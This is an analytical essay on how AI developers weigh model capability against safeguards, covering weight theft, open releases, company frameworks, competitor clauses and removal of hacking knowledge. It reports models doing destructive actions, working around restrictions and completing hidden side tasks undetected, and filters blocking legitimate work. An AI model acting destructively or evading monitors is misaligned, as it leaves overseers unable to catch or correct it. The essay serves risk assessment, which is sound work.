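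None of this protects against someone who has the model's files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model that use identical files. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos 5.1 for organisations it has vetted. A thief who copied the files could run the model without Fable's extra safeguards.

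Even a small chance of theft can change the comparison. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone steals the files and that all 1,000 harmful requests then go to an unprotected copy. This adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units to the old model's expected total and 50 to the new one's. The totals become 110 + q and 100 + 5q, so the break-even value of q drops from 12.5 to 2.5. A more capable model is probably a more attractive target, which would lower the break-even value further.

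Anyone can get a copy of an openly released model from the start. If all 1,000 requests went to copies without safeguards, the old model would give 1,000 units of help and the new one 5,000, and the tenfold improvement in refusals would have no effect. Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone changes them. When the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not block attempts to develop attacks on software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

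### Help that counts only above a threshold

The sum so far treats five answers worth 1 unit each as equal to one answer worth 5. For many kinds of harm this is wrong, because a person either gets enough help to succeed or doesn't. Suppose everyone who asks needs the same minimum amount of help from a single answer. The number of people who succeed is then:

| Help needed | Old model | New model |
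|---|---|---|
| 1 unit or less | 100 + q | 10 + q |
| More than 1 and up to 5 units | 0 | 10 + q |
| More than 5 units | 0 | 0 |

If people need very little help, the new model is better for every value of q. If they need 3 units, it is worse for every value of q, even with no determined misuse, because the old model's answers were not good enough to help them. Experts probably need less help than novices, so a developer has to estimate who is asking as well as how often.

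OpenAI uses a threshold of this kind. It rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show how hard it is to judge how close a model is to such a threshold. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, and the 10 who used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. No one produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8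 as its bar for a notable result.

Under a strict threshold, the gain makes no difference, since every protocol would have failed. But a user might repair some of the mistakes. If each remaining mistake had an independent one-in-five chance of repair, a protocol with 6.6 mistakes would work about once in 41,000 attempts, and one with 4.3 mistakes about once in 1,000. Reducing mistakes by about a third would then raise the chance of success 40-fold. The repair rate is invented, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out. Still, the calculation shows why a developer shouldn't assume that help grows in proportion to a test score.

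### What system cards report

Developers publish evidence on how their models handle harmful requests and on the models' dangerous abilities, but they rarely combine the two. The table shows both for four recent models.

| New model | Harmful requests | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Resistance to misuse more than doubled | Virology questions with images: 57.4% correct, against 48.3% for Opus 4.6 |
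| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Somewhat more bad answers to single harmful requests than recent Claude models | As good as Mythos 5 or better across the hacking tests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 | As good as Opus 5 or better on every hacking test in the card |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI strengthened protections against harmful hacking | Hacking ability rated "Critical", against "High" for GPT-5.6 |

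The figure on misuse resistance comes from *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test, far below both Claude models.

Only Mythos Preview clearly both refuses more and knows more. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 improved at hacking but handled harmful requests slightly worse, so any offset has to come from the filters around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, the model helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often, in a test without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. Claude Sonnet 5, according to its system card, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones.

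At OpenAI, too, abilities and protections have increased together. In 2025, OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and introduced a training method called safe completions. This method trains a model to help as much as is safe, whereas older training mostly taught it to choose between a full answer and a refusal. Refusal counts are less informative under this method, because a partial answer is not a refusal but may still help someone a little.

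OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for both hacking and biology. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) announced the company's first Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A reader can't simply multiply the two columns, because developers often measure them under different conditions. In its tests of dangerous biology abilities, Anthropic reports the highest score across several versions of a model, including one without its safety training. OpenAI says in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that it tests responses to disallowed requests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use. Multiplying a typical answer rate by a maximum ability gives something closer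 to an upper limit on casual misuse than an estimate of it.

The kind of harmful request a model answers also matters. Opus 5.5's slightly lower rate of harmless responses came mainly from requests about illegal substances, not weapons. A developer could make the comparison much more useful by having experts grade the harmful answers that the old and new models gave, which would replace the invented values of 1 and 5 with measurements.

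### Better aligned, but with more at stake

An AI model is *aligned* to the extent that it acts as its developers and users intend. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 system cards that a better-aligned model can carry more risk. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's clients because the guide takes them to harder terrain.

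Total damage is again frequency times severity. Suppose an old model carries out 1,000 tasks a month, does something unsafe in 1% of them and causes 1 unit of damage each time, for a total of 10 units. Its successor does something unsafe in only 0.1% of tasks. Because people trust it, they give it 5,000 tasks a month and access to more important systems, so each unsafe action causes 4 units. The total rises to 20. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that people will give models more important tasks and supervise them less actively.

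The *Overview* reports that the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier, a roughly 31-fold improvement. If that rate described all harm from the model's own actions, exposure and damage together would have to grow more than 31-fold to cancel the gain. But Anthropic's assessment concerns rare catastrophes, and a test of ordinary destructive actions is a weak guide to those. The company put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's skill at software and hacking made it better at working around restrictions, so greater ability can weaken the safeguards as well as increase the potential damage.

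The comparison with a guide leaves out people who bear the risk without choosing it. A climber hires a guide and chooses the mountain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* compares people to passengers on a plane partly powered by AI, who cannot choose to avoid the danger. The objection resembles the one about pedestrians and automated cars.

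Greater ability can also make the safety evidence less reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its conclusion on misalignment partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A month later, the company described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A developer could find fewer unsafe actions in such a model partly because its monitoring catches fewer of them.

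Anthropic sometimes avoids a full calculation by comparing a model with one it has already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reported that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had judged very low, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles French proof by reference system, but STRMTG requires two years of use, and Fable 5 had been on sale for about six weeks. A conclusion based on a reference model also has to change if the assessment of that model changes. In August, Anthropic raised its general assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in hacking tests.

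### What company frameworks let developers offset

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, surveys these frameworks, which mostly use two kinds of threshold in sequence. A capability threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer checks whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to allow further training or release.

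Companies set these thresholds separately for each domain, mainly biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-5.6 as High in two domains but not in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, revised in February 2026, also leads to a separate conclusion for each threat. Google's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". A developer therefore can't use a drop in cyber risk to justify skipping a safeguard that the biology threshold requires. The thresholds work as per-hazard limits between domains, although they are not numerical caps.

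Within a single domain, safeguards are meant to offset a model's greater capability. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model's capability profile to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it strengthened Astra's protections against harmful hacking because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic likewise chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters because of the model's greater ability, and accepted that they would block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable's strong safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone. This is similar to the French tramway case, where better wheels offset a tighter curve.

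The offset depends heavily on the estimate of how well the safeguards work. Anthropic writes that when it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the answer matters less. This is reasonable if the safeguards are as good as the company believes. If they are not, the developer has also spent less effort finding out how dangerous the model is, and in the invented example it would know neither p nor the 5.

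Safeguards can also change after release, even when the model doesn't. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the restored answers were probably harmless, and blocking them had hindered researchers. But an offset that held at launch may not hold afterwards, so a developer should repeat the comparison whenever it loosens a safeguard.

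Assessing each domain separately does not prevent all offsetting. Anthropic and OpenAI each group biological and chemical weapons in one domain, so a decrease in one could mask an increase in the other if the developer looked only at the overall rating. The frameworks mostly do not cover harms short of catastrophe. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on requests about biological weapons but did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. An overall score for harmful requests could hide these declines, and a company can accept worse results on surveillance without crossing a weapons threshold.

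Anthropic's policy also aims to ensure that its models do more good than harm for the world at large. This offsets a model's benefits against its harms, rather than one hazard against another. Anthropic gives security organisations access to Mythos models partly for this reason, since they can use the models' hacking skills to find and repair flaws. The benefit to defenders may well be large, but it isn't a reduction in the risk of misuse, and a developer that claims both should report them separately.

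### Marginal risk and competitors' safeguards

The choice of baseline can determine whether a new model's marginal risk is higher or lower than the old one's. In the invented example, if anyone can get 3 units of help from an open model, the old model adds nothing, because its answers give only 1 unit. The new model adds 2 units per answer, or 20 + 2q in total, so it is worse for every q. With no help available elsewhere and q = 0, the new model would instead halve the harm. If the open model gives 5 units or more, neither the old model nor the new one adds anything.

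The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes fixed standards from marginal ones. With a fixed standard, the developer sets the acceptable risk at one date and never adjusts it. Anthropic did something similar when it measured Mythos Preview's help in biology against the tools available in 2023. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards, and it doesn't adjust for changes unrelated to the company. A marginal standard does adjust for them, but it can let risk grow in steps too small to look alarming, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If each release raises total risk by 4%, 18 releases double it.

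A fixed baseline doesn't remove this problem if the limit is vague. In November 2026, graders estimated that reproducing a set of biology reports without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the threshold for help with novel weapons, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, a developer can accept a series of modest increases that add up to an unacceptable one.

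Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. In the Forum's 2025 survey, the three companies' rules were as follows:

| Company | When it may reconsider its safeguards | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protection | Overall risk of severe harm must not meaningfully increase; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |
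| Google | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols, or the model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones | The available models must not have demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks |
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must stay more conservative than that developer and call for regulation |

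Google's condition on available models applies only when the company adjusts its security levels. Anthropic's rule was in the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

These clauses assume that a second source of dangerous help adds no risk if that help is already available elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why total risk can still rise. A company can rarely be sure how capable a competitor's model is or how weak its safeguards are. If the company's own model is more capable, people gain help they could not get before.

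The total can also rise because some harms grow with the number of users. Models may give bad health advice or respond badly to someone who is suicidal, and the people affected were not searching for the least protected model. Suppose a company has 100 million users and 0.5 serious incidents per million users a year, while a competitor with weaker safeguards has 10 million users and 2 incidents per million. The total is 50 + 20 = 70 incidents a year. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards and its rate rises to 1.8 per million, it is still more protective than its competitor, but the total rises to 180 + 20 = 200.

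The clauses are easier to defend when the concern is determined misuse. Someone willing to search for the weakest safeguards will use the competitor's model anyway, so if the two models are equally capable, a company prevents little of this harm by keeping stronger safeguards. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would rule out the change in the example if the company counted incidents among ordinary users. But the Forum describes that condition as referring to severe harm, so many of those incidents might not count.

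The brief also warns that standards could fall more widely. One company's weak release could trigger several others' competitor clauses at once, or each company could relax its safeguards a little in turn. STRMTG bars poor reference systems, but the competitor clauses let the weakest safeguards in the industry influence what every other company may do.

### Removing the dangerous knowledge

A developer can also reduce what a model knows. This lowers the help per answer in every channel, including for people who have the files. In the invented example, with the new model still answering 10 of the 1,000 ordinary requests, the break-even value of q changes as follows:

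| Help per answer from the new model | New model is worse once q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 |
| 4.5 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 1 | never |

Perfect refusals would raise the break-even value only to 25. Lowering the help from 5 units to 3 would raise it further, but a 10% cut, to 4.5, would have little effect.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose files it planned to publish by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, and a similar version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking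 skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two further results for comparison.

| Model compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro (81%) | Score | Difference for K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without the removal | 90.5% | −9.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | +47.7 points |

The conclusion depends on the baseline. The removal partly worked, since it doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%. It also moved the model from above its open rival to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim not to release open files that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But K3.1 Pro still solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as the model it replaces. A global-equivalence criterion with Kimi K3 as the baseline would need some other decrease to offset this, and refusals could hardly provide it, because people who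 download the files can modify the model.

Moonshot's aim is a marginal standard and has the same weakness as the competitor clauses. If two open developers each promise only not to exceed the other's best model, neither has a reason to stay far below it, and one release by a less careful third company raises the limit for both. The limit can rise quickly, as it did in the three months between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

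The removal probably had a limited effect because much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it. K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Cutting its hacking score to the predecessor's 33.3% would probably have removed much of its coding ability. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems, so the cut would also have hurt defenders.

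Safeguards suit a model that a company runs on its own computers, where it can keep the knowledge for vetted users, watch for misuse and tighten a filter after a mistake. Removing knowledge suits a model whose files the company publishes, because publishing largely gives up those options. The company then has to base the comparison on what the model can do without its safeguards, and it needs a larger margin for error because no one can recall copies that people have already downloaded.
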